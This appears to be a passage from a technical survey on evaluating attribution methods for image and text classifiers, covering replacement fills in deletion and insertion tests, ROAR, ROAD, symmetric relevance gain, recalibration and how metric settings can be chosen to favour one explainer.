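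Blücher and colleagues quantify these differences with the R-OMS ("reference out-of-model-scope") score, which is the area under the deletion curve when features are removed in random order. In the four-feature example, this area was 0.508. By their measure of spread, the choice of fill changed the score most (0.188), followed by the number of patches (0.074), the model (0.055) and the shape of the patches (0.037). *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) also reports that switching the fill between black, white, random and uniform values significantly changed the values of faithfulness metrics.

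### Two features and two winners

A change in the general level of the scores would do no harm if the explainers kept their order. A linear model with two features shows why they may not. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2$$

and let the input be $(1, 5)$, so that the score is 8. Gradient saliency gives the two features scores of 3 and 1 and therefore removes $x_1$ first. Gradient times input gives them 3 and 5 and removes $x_2$ first. The table compares two replacement rules, one that sets a removed feature to zero and one that lowers it by one.

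| Replacement rule | Explainer | Heights | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | Gradient times input | 8, 3, 0 | 3.5 |
| Set to zero | Gradient | 8, 5, 0 | 4.5 |
| Lower by one | Gradient times input | 8, 7, 4 | 6.5 |
| Lower by one | Gradient | 8, 5, 4 | 5.5 |

For the same model, input and pair of maps, gradient times input scores better under the first rule, and the gradient does under the second.

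Lowering by one may look artificial, but it is what mean replacement does if the averages of the two features are 0 and 4. A value of 5 for $x_2$ is then only slightly above normal. It contributes 5 points to the score compared with zero and 1 point compared with a typical input, and both statements are true. In general, replacing feature $i$ of a linear model with the value $r_i$ lowers the score by

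$$w_i\,(x_i - r_i),$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's weight. The best order for both curves sorts the features by this quantity, so the rule helps to define what a correct ranking is.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for linear models in general. By its Proposition 3.1, if removed features are replaced by zero, then gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all give the best deletion order, provided that the last three also use zero as their reference value. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients both score a feature by $w_i x_i$, the drop in output when it is removed. RISE returns a constant plus half of that product, which doesn't affect the order. In the example, RISE would score the features 5.5 and 6.5.

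According to Proposition 3.2, gradient saliency and SmoothGrad have the lowest deletion area when each removed feature has random noise added to it, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. On a linear model the two methods are identical, because the gradient is the same everywhere. The proposition has the wrong sign, because the noise averages 0.5 and adding it raises the expected score wherever a weight is positive. In the example, the gradient's order removes $x_1$ first, which gives expected heights of 8, 9.5 and 10 and an area of 9.25. Removing $x_2$ first gives heights of 8, 8.5 and 10 and an area of 8.75, so the gradient's order is the worse of the two.

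The error is in the last step of the proof in Appendix B. The first removed weight appears most often in the sum to be minimised, so the smallest weights should come first, but the proof puts the largest first. The proof of Proposition 3.1 ends the same way, but correctly, because setting a positive contribution to zero subtracts it. Proposition 3.2 would hold if the noise were subtracted instead of added, which is why the example above lowers the features. If the noise averaged zero, every removal order would have the same expected area on a linear model.

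The main conclusion still holds after the correction. The weights determine the best order when a rule shifts every feature by the same amount, and the weights times the values determine it when features are replaced by zero. But the proposition doesn't describe the "uniform" rule in the paper's experiments, which overwrites a pixel with noise instead of adding noise to it. On a linear model, that rule has the same average effect as a constant fill of 0.5, and in general neither explainer gives the best order for it.

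A corollary extends both propositions to insertion, with the same sign error for noise. In the example, when features are replaced with zero, the insertion areas are 4.5 for gradient times input and 3.5 for the gradient. When features are lowered by one instead, the areas are 5.5 and 6.5. So on a linear model, insertion depends on the replacement rule exactly as much as deletion does.

### Fifteen explainers under eleven rules

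Picard and colleagues then tested real networks. They took a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and more than 15 explainers, all at the default settings of one software library, and computed deletion scores on more than 2,000 validation images. They repeated the evaluation with eleven replacement rules:

- constant colours (zero, the data set's mean, its median, the average colour of the image itself, or a random colour)
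- noise (uniform or normal)
- shuffled pixels, either across the whole image or within a small area
- images with scrambled frequencies, in which either the magnitudes or the phases are permuted

The deletion ranking changed so much from one replacement rule to another that Picard and colleagues consider it unreliable for comparing explainers. They warn that someone could choose a rule to favour a particular explainer. The insertion ranking, computed on 14,000 explanations, was much steadier. They also tested a vision transformer with nine rules and 6,000 explanations, and found deletion as unreliable as on the ResNet50 and insertion slightly unstable too.

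Insertion should be just as sensitive in theory, so Picard and colleagues investigated whether *off-distribution inputs*, which are unlike the model's training data, could explain its steadiness. At each step of each curve, they used the network's internal features to measure the distance from the edited image to its nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion area came from images far from the training data. Deletion showed the opposite pattern, with about 80% of its area coming from early steps, when the image was still mostly intact.

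This follows partly from the shape of the curves. A deletion curve is highest at the start, when little has changed, so most of its area lies there. An insertion run starts from an image made entirely of fill. Picard and colleagues argue that insertion therefore rewards explainers that pull the image out of this abnormal state in as few steps as possible. An explainer good at this will do well whatever the fill. If they are right, the rankings agree because they all measure the same ability, which may not be faithfulness.

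The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Distance from the training data is a matter of degree, so the 80% depends on the threshold chosen. The transformer's insertion runs also start from pure fill, yet its rankings were less steady. Picard and colleagues attribute this to its architecture and training. The eleven rules also leave out blur, the fill that Petsiuk and colleagues chose for insertion. A blurred photograph keeps its layout and colours, so the results for black or noisy starting images may not apply to blur.

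### Removing information while keeping the image normal

From these results, Picard and colleagues derive two requirements for a replacement rule. It should remove the information in the pixels it covers and keep the edited image close to the training data. They measured the first by how far the model's logits fell as the fill covered more pixels, and the second by the same distance as before. The two requirements conflicted among the existing rules, because those that removed more information also pushed the image further from the training data.

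Many fills also give the model evidence for some class. When Picard and colleagues gave the ResNet50 images that contained only fill, it predicted a class with high confidence for most of the eight fills they tried. With such a fill, an insertion curve starts with that evidence already present, and a deletion curve ends with it. Running the model once on the fully replaced input is a quick way to check whether a fill has this problem.

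A generative model can fill the gap with a realistic patch, but Picard and colleagues object that it can also restore the removed feature. They use the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map of this classifier highlights the snow, so deletion removes the snow first. The generative model then fills the gap with snow again, because the rest of the image shows a dog in a winter landscape. The classifier's score stays high, and the faithful map gets a poor result. An unfaithful map that highlights the dog does no better, because the generator replaces the dog with more snow. In another of their examples, one map removes scattered random pixels and another removes structured regions, but the generator reconstructs much the same picture from both, and their deletion scores are equal.

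Whether this is a defect depends on the question. A conditional fill measures what the removed pixels add to what the rest of the picture already implies. If the trees and the light imply snow, the snowy pixels add little, and a small drop in the score is the correct answer. But testing whether the classifier relies on snow requires the snow to disappear, so a conditional fill is the wrong choice for that test.

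Blücher and colleagues rate generated fills much more favourably, partly because the two papers interpret nearly the same measurement differently. Both track how much of the model's original output remains as the fill covers more of the image. Blücher and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of reliability, because the model can still use the pixels that are left. By this standard, a diffusion model, a type of image generator, gave the best fills. Picard and colleagues treat a high score as a sign that the fill has failed to remove information. The measurement alone can't separate the two cases, since the score stays high both when the fill doesn't interfere with the model's use of the remaining pixels and when the fill puts the removed evidence back.

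Blücher and colleagues also compared the diffusion fills with simply dropping the patches on a vision transformer. The two methods gave closely matching scores and similar internal activations. Dropping patches can't put any evidence back, so the diffusion fills probably didn't restore much on average either. However, this test removed patches at random, so its average result gives little reassurance about a map that selects all the snow.

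Picard and colleagues propose a replacement image made for each model. They search for an image that produces zero activations in the layer just before the output, so that only the constant terms of the last layer determine the logits. To keep the image from turning into meaningless noise, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at its average over the data set and adjust only the phases $\varphi$:

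$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\ \Big\| f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big)\Big\|_2^2.$$

Here $r$ holds the fixed strengths, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns frequencies back into an image, and $f_\ell$ gives the activations of the chosen layer. The resulting images differ greatly between models, which fits the claim that no single image is empty for all of them. On the ResNet50, this fill balanced the two requirements better than the existing rules did.

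Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not find the best image. The search also makes the activations small only for the complete image, while most of a deletion curve is measured with pieces of it pasted into another photograph, where they may not be neutral. Each model needs its own fill, so a difference in scores between two models may come from the fills. A better compromise is also not yet evidence that explainers are ranked more correctly.

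### Symmetric relevance gain

Blücher and colleagues change how the curves are summarised instead of searching for the right fill. They built 40 test set-ups from five fills, four patch counts (25 to 5,000 per image) and the two ResNet50 networks. On 100 ImageNet images, they ranked six explainers and a random order under each set-up. The set-ups produced 17 different rankings with MoRF removal and 23 with LeRF removal. The table shows the order of three of the explainers under two of the fills.

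| Fill | MoRF, best to worst | LeRF, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Patches from training images | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient saliency | LRP, gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | LRP, gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient saliency |

Integrated Gradients comes first in two of these four rankings and last in the other two, because the fill limits how far an explainer can beat a random order in each test. Let $R$ be the area for a random order, on a scale from 0 to 1. A MoRF curve can't go below 0, so its area can beat the random one by at most $R$. A LeRF curve can't go above 1, so its area can beat the random one by at most $1 - R$. If a harsh fill destroys the prediction after a few patches, $R$ is small, and even an excellent explainer can't beat a random order by much under MoRF. A gentle fill makes $R$ large, which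 limits LeRF in the same way. Consistent with these limits, the explainers' MoRF curves moved further apart as $R$ rose (a correlation of 0.88), and their LeRF curves moved closer together (−0.92). Under the harshest fills, a random order beat established explainers in both tests.

The *symmetric relevance gain* (SRG) adds the two improvements over random, and $R$ cancels:

$$\mathrm{SRG} = (R - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{MoRF}}) + (\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{LeRF}} - R) = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{LeRF}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{MoRF}}.$$

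The LeRF area equals the insertion area when both runs use the same fill. SRG is therefore the usual insertion area minus deletion area, except that both curves must use the same fill rule.

With SRG, the 40 set-ups gave only seven different rankings, which disagreed only on the order of neighbouring explainers near the bottom. The scores also varied less across the set-ups. The variance of LRP's score was 0.0005 for SRG, compared with 0.0110 for the MoRF improvement and 0.0128 for the LeRF improvement.

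The two-feature model is a counterexample to Blücher and colleagues' conclusion that SRG decouples the evaluation from the replacement rule. Replacing a feature with zero gives an SRG of 1 for gradient times input and −1 for the gradient, and lowering it by one instead swaps the two values. SRG subtracts two areas, which cancels the rule's effect on the level of the random curve but not its effect on which feature matters more.

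Picard and colleagues tested SRG on the ResNet50 with ten rules and twelve explainers, and the rankings still changed with the rule. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues saw more agreement because their fills removed less information. The size of the comparison probably contributed too, because twelve explainers form 66 pairs that can swap places, while six explainers and a random order form only 21. A longer list will therefore look less stable even if each pair is equally reliable. This means the two experiments conflict less than their conclusions do. SRG removes one source of disagreement and is a better summary than the deletion area alone, but the evaluator still has to choose a rule and justify it. Half of the score also comes from insertion, which produces many off-distribution images.

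### When the explainer and the metric share a rule

Occlusion, RISE, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients each use their own replacement rule or reference input. If the metric uses the same one as an explainer, that explainer has an unfair advantage, because it is scored under the same conditions used to compute its attributions.

On a linear model, Integrated Gradients with the starting input $r$ gives feature $i$ the score $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, exactly the quantity that determines the best order when the metric also replaces removed features with their values in $r$. In the two-feature example, starting from $(0, 0)$ gives the scores 3 and 5, and starting from $(0, 4)$ gives 3 and 1. The first version does better if the metric replaces removed features with zeros, and the second does better if it uses the averages 0 and 4.

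Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values for the standard ResNet50 with four different fills, using 25 patches per image, and evaluated each version with each of the same four fills. When the metric used an inpainting algorithm called cv2, Shapley values based on the same algorithm had an SRG of 0.47, while mean-based Shapley values, the worst match, had 0.40. Matching fills gave the best result in six of the eight comparisons (four fills, each evaluated with SRG and with MoRF alone), and were within 0.0015 of the best in the other two.

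They find this reassuring because even the worst match beat LRP, the best competing explainer, which scored 0.35. That is a fair reading for Shapley values, which had a comfortable lead, but the result is less reassuring for closer comparisons. The mismatch lowered the score by 0.07, while LRP was only 0.02 ahead of PredDiff, an occlusion-based method that scored 0.33 with a matching fill. With a different fill, PredDiff might have been further behind. LRP and gradient saliency have no fill to match, so they can't gain this advantage.

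Using the same fill in the explainer and the metric can be appropriate. If an explainer is meant to describe the effect of replacing pixels with the mean, mean replacement is the natural way to check it. A comparison between explainers is fairer if every explainer that needs a fill uses the metric's, or if the metric uses a fill that none of the explainers use. Either way, readers need to know both the explainers' fill rules and the metric's, which is another reason not to call them all "the baseline".

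### Radar images of floods

*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) studies a network that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images. Hardly any replacement value looks empty in these images in the way that grey or black can in a photograph. Water usually looks dark because it returns little of the radar signal, so filling a patch with the lowest value tends to make it look like water.

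They trained the network on part of a set of about 450 labelled images and explained its output with an occlusion method, using five fills for the same 32 × 32 patches. The maps disagreed about what the network relied on:

- The lowest value made the background look important in nearly every scene.
- The background's mean colour made water count as evidence for the flood prediction in some types of scene and as evidence against it in others. Random local colours and patches from other images gave similar maps.
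- Shuffling the pixels made the shorelines stand out, since it mixes water and land wherever a patch contains both.

Schlegel and Hänsch used a deletion test to find out which maps were faithful, and they ran into the same problem. They first replaced pixels with Gaussian noise, but the network classified the noisy regions as water regardless of what had been there before. They then switched to a rule that depends on the class, replacing water pixels with the image's average background value and background pixels with its average water value. The curve tracked the overlap between predicted and labelled water on a scale from 0 to 1.

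Maps based on the lowest value did badly in this test, with deletion areas mostly above 0.7. Maps that ranked water above background did best, and some of those based on shuffling reached about 0.3. Schlegel and Hänsch suspect that the good results for shuffling may be a coincidence. In scenes with narrow rivers, almost every patch that contains water also contains a shoreline, so a map that responds to broken shorelines will highlight the water anyway.

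The replacement rule also partly explains why the water-first maps succeed. The score measures overlap within the area that the network originally marked as water, so overwriting that area with background values lowers the score almost directly, while overwriting land can lower it only by affecting the surroundings. With only two classes, no fill could avoid this problem entirely, because anything that stops looking like water starts to look like land. The test therefore measures how the prediction responds to adding evidence for the opposite class, which is a stronger intervention than removing evidence.

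## Handling inputs the model was never trained on

A score can fall during deletion because evidence has been removed or because a half-erased image is unlike the model's training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the evidence, but the original network could not use it. Insertion has the same problem. In Picard and colleagues' experiment, about 80% of the area under the insertion curve came from images far from the training data.

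Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object that for one fixed model, the evaluator's change to the input clearly caused the fall in output. The problem they see instead is that a model's output on unfamiliar inputs depends partly on chance factors such as its random starting weights, whereas people expect an attribution map to reflect what the model learned from data.

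Their example is a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. Masking the word always leaves a lone mask token, an input that never occurred in training. Suppose one training run happens to give that token a positive score of 0.9 and another gives it 0.2, while both give "superb" 0.95. Masking "superb" then lowers the score by 0.05 in the first run and by 0.75 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

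### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy, *ROAR* (remove and retrain), lets a new model get used to the holes:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scored 10% of each image's pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from random starting weights on the modified training images, and measure its accuracy on the modified test images.
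4. Average the accuracy over five such networks, then repeat the process for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

A faster fall in accuracy indicates a better explainer. On ImageNet and two other photograph datasets, one of birds and one of food, gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that blocks negative signals) all did worse than a random order. SmoothGrad did no better than random. Two related methods did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared noisy gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance.

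These results took a lot of computing. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 explainers and built 540 modified data sets, including some that kept the top pixels instead of removing them. They trained five networks on each data set, for a total of 2,700 training runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 runs for eight explainers, and used the small images of CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have taken too long.

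A more basic objection is that ROAR never tests the network that produced the maps. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. Their own experiment on artificial data shows how far the original and retrained models can differ. They generated 16 features, only four of which carried signal about the label, and fitted a least-squares model. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, as the worst possible ranking would. The original model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until informative features were removed too.

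Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining wrongly rewarded a bad ranking. But all 16 features shared a noise component, and a least-squares model uses the features without signal to subtract that noise from the others. Removing those features lowered the original model's accuracy because the model did depend on them. Retrained models could cancel the noise using the four signal features alone. ROAR therefore correctly found which features carry information about the label, but not which features the original model used.

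Correlated features cause a similar difficulty. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) warn in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* that retraining may give inaccurate results when features are correlated. Suppose two columns of a table are identical and the original model uses only the first. If the first column is removed, a retrained model uses the second and loses no accuracy. An attribution map that wrongly credits the second column gets the same result, since removing that column doesn't reduce accuracy either. Hooker and colleagues expect redundancy to show up as a sudden drop in accuracy once the last copy is removed, but an evaluator can't tell from that drop which copy the original model relied on.

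### When the shape of the hole gives away the class

Retraining also lets the new network learn from where pixels were removed. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which the classifier must determine whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map covers the object, so removing the pixels it highlights leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained network can infer the answer from the hole's position, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the good map a poor score.

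They express this with mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ tells us about $B$. For the filled image $x'$, the class $C$ and the mask $M$ that marks the removed pixels,

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. On the right, $I(C;x'\mid M)$ is the information in the surviving pixel values, which is what the test should measure, and $I(C;M)$ is the information in the shape of the mask. The subtracted term could offset the mask's information, but it is zero if the missing pixels can be identified exactly from the filled image, because the mask then adds nothing to that image. A constant fill makes the missing pixels easy to identify.

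To find out how much the masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone. With masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. Leaked information keeps accuracy high whether the most relevant pixels are removed first (MoRF) or the least relevant are (LeRF), which makes an explainer look worse under MoRF and better under LeRF. This is consistent with their results from retraining with a constant fill, where the SmoothGrad version ranked last of four Integrated Gradients variants under MoRF and first under LeRF.

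Their alternative, *ROAD* (remove and debias), fills in the missing pixels so that they are hard to detect. It assumes that each missing pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weight 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the averages form a system of linear equations, which a computer solves quickly. ROAD adds a little random noise to the filled-in values to keep a network from recognising the pattern. It then measures the accuracy of the original network, without retraining.

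Rong and colleagues ranked eight explainers under each set-up and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

| Rankings compared | Constant fill | Noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

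The ROAD paper concluded that evaluators can skip retraining, because it barely changed the ranking once the fill was in place. Evaluating one explainer took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

Keeping the original network is an advantage if the aim is to measure faithfulness. The explanation for the better agreement between MoRF and LeRF is less certain. With a constant fill, they disagreed just as much without retraining, when the network had no chance to learn from the pattern of removed pixels. Leakage through a retrained network can't explain that disagreement, so the linear fill probably also helps by making the images less unusual. The eight explainers tested were all versions of Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation. Agreement between the two removal orders also doesn't show that either ranking is correct. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) adds that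 ROAD works only for images, because averaging neighbours makes no sense for the columns of a table or the words of a sentence.

### Smooth maps have an advantage

Both ROAR and ROAD are sensitive to how scattered the removed pixels are. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) applied ROAR to bird photographs using two kinds of random mask, neither of which uses any information about the model. The retrained network had 71% accuracy after removing half of the pixels at random places, but only 28% after removing one random rectangle of the same area. Scattered holes do little harm because the remaining pixels around them show what was there, while a rectangle can hide a whole bird.

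This casts some doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, whereas the others removed pixels spread across the image. The random control also removed scattered pixels, so part of the two methods' advantage may come from the shape of their masks. Random patches of a similar size would be a fairer control.

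Song and colleagues then blurred existing attribution maps. They used nine kinds of map, three data sets and three removal levels, which gave 81 comparisons. Blurring the map lowered the network's accuracy, and so improved the explainer's score, in 76 comparisons under ROAR and 78 under ROAD. A blur filter doesn't use the model, so it can't add information about the model to the map. Song and colleagues infer that a better ROAR score is not in itself evidence of a more informative map.

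That inference is sound, but it doesn't mean that the blurred maps are less faithful. Reversing all the scores in a map loses no information about the model, yet it turns a good ranking into a bad one. The quality of a map's ranking is therefore separate from the amount of information in the map, and blurring might improve the ranking of a noisy map just as averaging improves other noisy measurements. The random rectangles are stronger evidence of bias. Song and colleagues recommend reporting each map's total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring scores differ, alongside its ROAR score. Across explainers, total variation alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variance in accuracy.

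### Deleting words, masking them and training for it

An evaluator can delete words from text outright, but this doesn't guarantee a familiar input. Deleting five words from "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" can leave "The plot is superb", a fluent sentence with a claim that isn't in the original, whereas masking the same words leaves visible gaps.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove words from the input of BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that they had trained as classifiers:

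- deleting the word, which shortens the sentence
- putting the special mask token in its place
- changing the attention mask so that the model ignores that position
- setting the word's internal vector to zero
- averaging the prediction over replacement words that a language model proposes

Each method removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words, and the model's accuracy was used as a sign of how familiar the result was to it. The mask token and the attention mask did best, and the better of the two kept up to 5.5 percentage points more accuracy than the third-best method. On film reviews, deleting words lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than hiding them with the attention mask. Proposed replacements regularly did more than 10 points worse than the best method, whereas Blücher and colleagues reported good results for generated fills in images.

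BERT and RoBERTa are trained to fill in masked words, so their training inputs include the mask token. Most current chat models are trained to predict the next word and have no such token, so the ranking of these five methods may not hold for them.

The choice of removal method matters much less if the classifier is also trained on incomplete inputs. Hase and colleagues' *counterfactual training* adds to each training batch a copy of every example with 50% to 95% of its words removed at random and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points over six data sets and raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points. The differences between the removal methods almost disappeared.

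Counterfactual training also changed the metric scores. LIME's comprehensiveness fell on all five data sets in the main comparison, for example from 52.0 to 36.3 points on a set of yes-or-no questions. The ranking of explainers could change as well. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, LIME had a sufficiency of 20.0 on the standard models, where lower is better. Anchors, a method that looks for a few words that nearly always preserve the prediction, scored 11.9. After counterfactual training, LIME was ahead with 27.1 to Anchors' 31.0. Hase and colleagues argue that scores are easier to improve on standard models because odd inputs easily push the model's confidence towards 0 or 1.

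Unlike ROAR, this approach can test a single map, and it needs only one training run. However, scores from a model trained on incomplete inputs may not hold for an existing classifier, so the test describes the right model only if developers also deploy the specially trained version. Hase and colleagues make the same complaint about EVAL-X, an earlier proposal that uses a separate model for evaluation. The training also changes how the model handles gaps. Because the label stays the same when most of the words are removed, the model learns how likely each label is given the remaining words. The test then partly measures how well those words predict the label in the data, as it does with a conditional fill.

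Later work suggests that this training is feasible. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on masked text and found no loss of performance on 16 data sets. A statistical test indicated that masked inputs were no longer off-distribution. *F-Fidelity* (2024) builds a fine-tuning step into the metric and reports better assessments than earlier metrics on several types of data. It leaves fine-tuning with little training data to future work, which matters to evaluators who have a model but not its training data.

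### Dropping patches from vision transformers

In 2022, Jain, Salman and colleagues used the term *missingness bias* for the distortion that arises when the fill itself influences a model's prediction. With a vision transformer, an evaluator can drop patches instead of filling them. The remaining patches keep their position labels, so the model still receives each one's location in the image.

Dropping patches removes the need for a fill, but the input may still be unlike the training data. A transformer trained only on complete images has not been trained on inputs with a quarter of the patches, just as a text classifier has not been trained on sentences missing most of their words. The close match that Blücher and colleagues found between dropped patches and diffusion fills under random removal is encouraging. The method also restricts the test to whole patches. A typical transformer cuts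 a 224 × 224 image into 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels, so the evaluator must average a finer map within each square and loses any differences between its pixels. Results for a transformer also don't carry over to a ResNet50 that someone wants to explain.

### Recalibrating the model's confidence

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, leave both the network and the fill alone and correct the output. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.8. They found that covering features often breaks this match. A common repair, temperature scaling, divides the logits $z_k$ by a number $T$ before converting them to probabilities:

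$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

A $T$ above 1 makes the model less confident. The usual procedure fits one $T$ on intact inputs. Decker and colleagues' method, ReCalX, fits a separate $T$ for each range of removal levels. It uses 200 labelled examples, with ten partly covered versions of each example for every range. The order of the classes stays the same for every input.

The tests covered older networks, a vision transformer and SigLIP, which matches images with text. When removed regions were filled with black, the transformer's highest calibration error at any removal level was 0.262. Ordinary temperature scaling raised it to 0.306, while ReCalX lowered it to 0.008. For SigLIP, ReCalX lowered the error from 0.201 to 0.030. Newer architectures can therefore also be miscalibrated when an evaluator fills in the removed parts of an image.

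The evidence that attributions improve is more limited. For tabular data, Decker and colleagues ranked the columns by averaging Shapley values over 1,000 rows, then ran ROAR. On an electricity data set, removing the top three columns raised the loss by 33% with ReCalX and by 24% without it. This version of ROAR avoids leakage through the mask because it removes the same columns from every row. But ReCalX fits its temperatures to the true labels, and ROAR measures information about those same labels, so an improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the attributions are more faithful to the original model.

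For images, the main result is that small changes to the input altered the maps less after recalibration. With LIME and black fills on the transformer, average sensitivity fell from 1.50 to 1.16, though a stable map can still be wrong. Decker and colleagues also show examples in which the scores concentrate more on the object, but these are only evidence that the maps are plausible.

The proven bound on how far poor calibration can shift an explanation is too loose to be useful. At 95% confidence, the bound on the mean squared difference is at least 4.9, but this difference can never exceed 4 because Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1.

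Recalibration could also change the result of a deletion test, even if the maps stay the same. In the earlier example, rankings P and Q had deletion areas of 0.66 and 0.52 when measured in probabilities, so Q won. Dividing the logits by 5 at every step after the intact input changes the areas to 0.59 and 0.60, so P wins. An evaluator who recalibrates therefore has to report the temperatures as part of the metric settings. Recalibration also can't correct a wrong prediction. If a grey patch makes the network predict "shower curtain", a higher temperature lowers the confidence of that prediction but doesn't change the predicted class.

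### Choosing a remedy

For an existing model, ROAD and patch dropping stay closest to the question of faithfulness, while ROAR suits questions about the data.

| Remedy | What it measures | Extra cost | Which model it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | How much information about the label the map's top features hold that a new model can't find elsewhere | A training run for every explainer, removal level and repeat | The retrained models |
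| ROAD | How far accuracy falls when smooth colour replaces the top pixels | A system of linear equations per edited image | The original model |
| Training on masked inputs | How much the score changes in a model that has practised with gaps | One training or fine-tuning run, and access to training data | The specially trained model |
| Dropping patches | How much the score changes when patches disappear without a fill | None | The original model, if it is a vision transformer |
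| Recalibration | How much the score changes after a correction for typical overconfidence or underconfidence at each removal level | A few hundred labelled examples | The original model with rescaled outputs |

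## Checking whether a ranking survives other settings, images and models

A comparison of explainers usually ranks them using one set of metric settings, one sample of images and one or two models. Anyone who wants to rely on that ranking elsewhere needs to know how easily it changes. They can search for settings that overturn it, or repeat the comparison with other metrics, images and models.

### Choosing metric settings to get a result

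Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, treat the choice of metric settings as an attack on the evaluation. They compared LRP, gradient saliency and KernelSHAP on handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST) and ImageNet photographs. The attacker could choose among settings that are common in published work:

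- three step sizes (14, 28 or 56 pixels for the small images, and 112, 224 or 448 for ImageNet)
- three replacement rules (normally distributed noise, uniform noise or blur)
- attribution scores with or without normalisation

These options give 18 combinations. The starting settings were the middle step size, uniform noise and no normalisation. The score was the area under the deletion curve, so lower is better. On MNIST, switching from noise to blur was enough to change the winner:

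| Explainer | Area with uniform noise | Area with blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Gradient saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP moves from last place to first. Neither rule is a mistake, since each gives "missing" a different meaning.

Wickstrøm and colleagues define two attacks. Let $F(e, a)$ be the quality of the map $e$ under the metric settings $a$, with higher values better (here, minus the deletion area), and let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of acceptable settings. *Intra-manipulation* looks for the settings that give a single explainer its best score:

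$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} F(e, a).$$

*Inter-manipulation* favours one explainer $m$ over its rivals, with the same settings for all of them:

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ F(e_m, a) - \sum_{m'\neq m} F(e_{m'}, a).$$

Intra-manipulation lowered LRP's area on MNIST from 25.20 to 7.86, but part of that drop is probably an artefact. Areas this large suggest that the evaluation sums the model's outputs over the steps without dividing by the number of steps. A 28 × 28 digit needs 28 steps of 28 pixels but only 14 steps of 56, so doubling the step size roughly halves the area even if the curve stays the same. If the attack used the largest step, 56 pixels, the average height of the curve fell from 0.90 to 0.56, a drop of 38% instead of 69%.

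Inter-manipulation is more worrying because a reader would see a comparison that used the same test for every explainer. The table shows which explainer had the lowest area under the curve for each choice of settings.

| Data set | Starting settings | Chosen to favour LRP | Chosen to favour gradient saliency | Chosen to favour KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gradient saliency | LRP | Gradient saliency | Gradient saliency |
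| FashionMNIST | Gradient saliency | Gradient saliency | Gradient saliency | Gradient saliency |
| PneumoniaMNIST | LRP | LRP | Gradient saliency | KernelSHAP |
| ImageNet | Gradient saliency | Gradient saliency | Gradient saliency | Gradient saliency |

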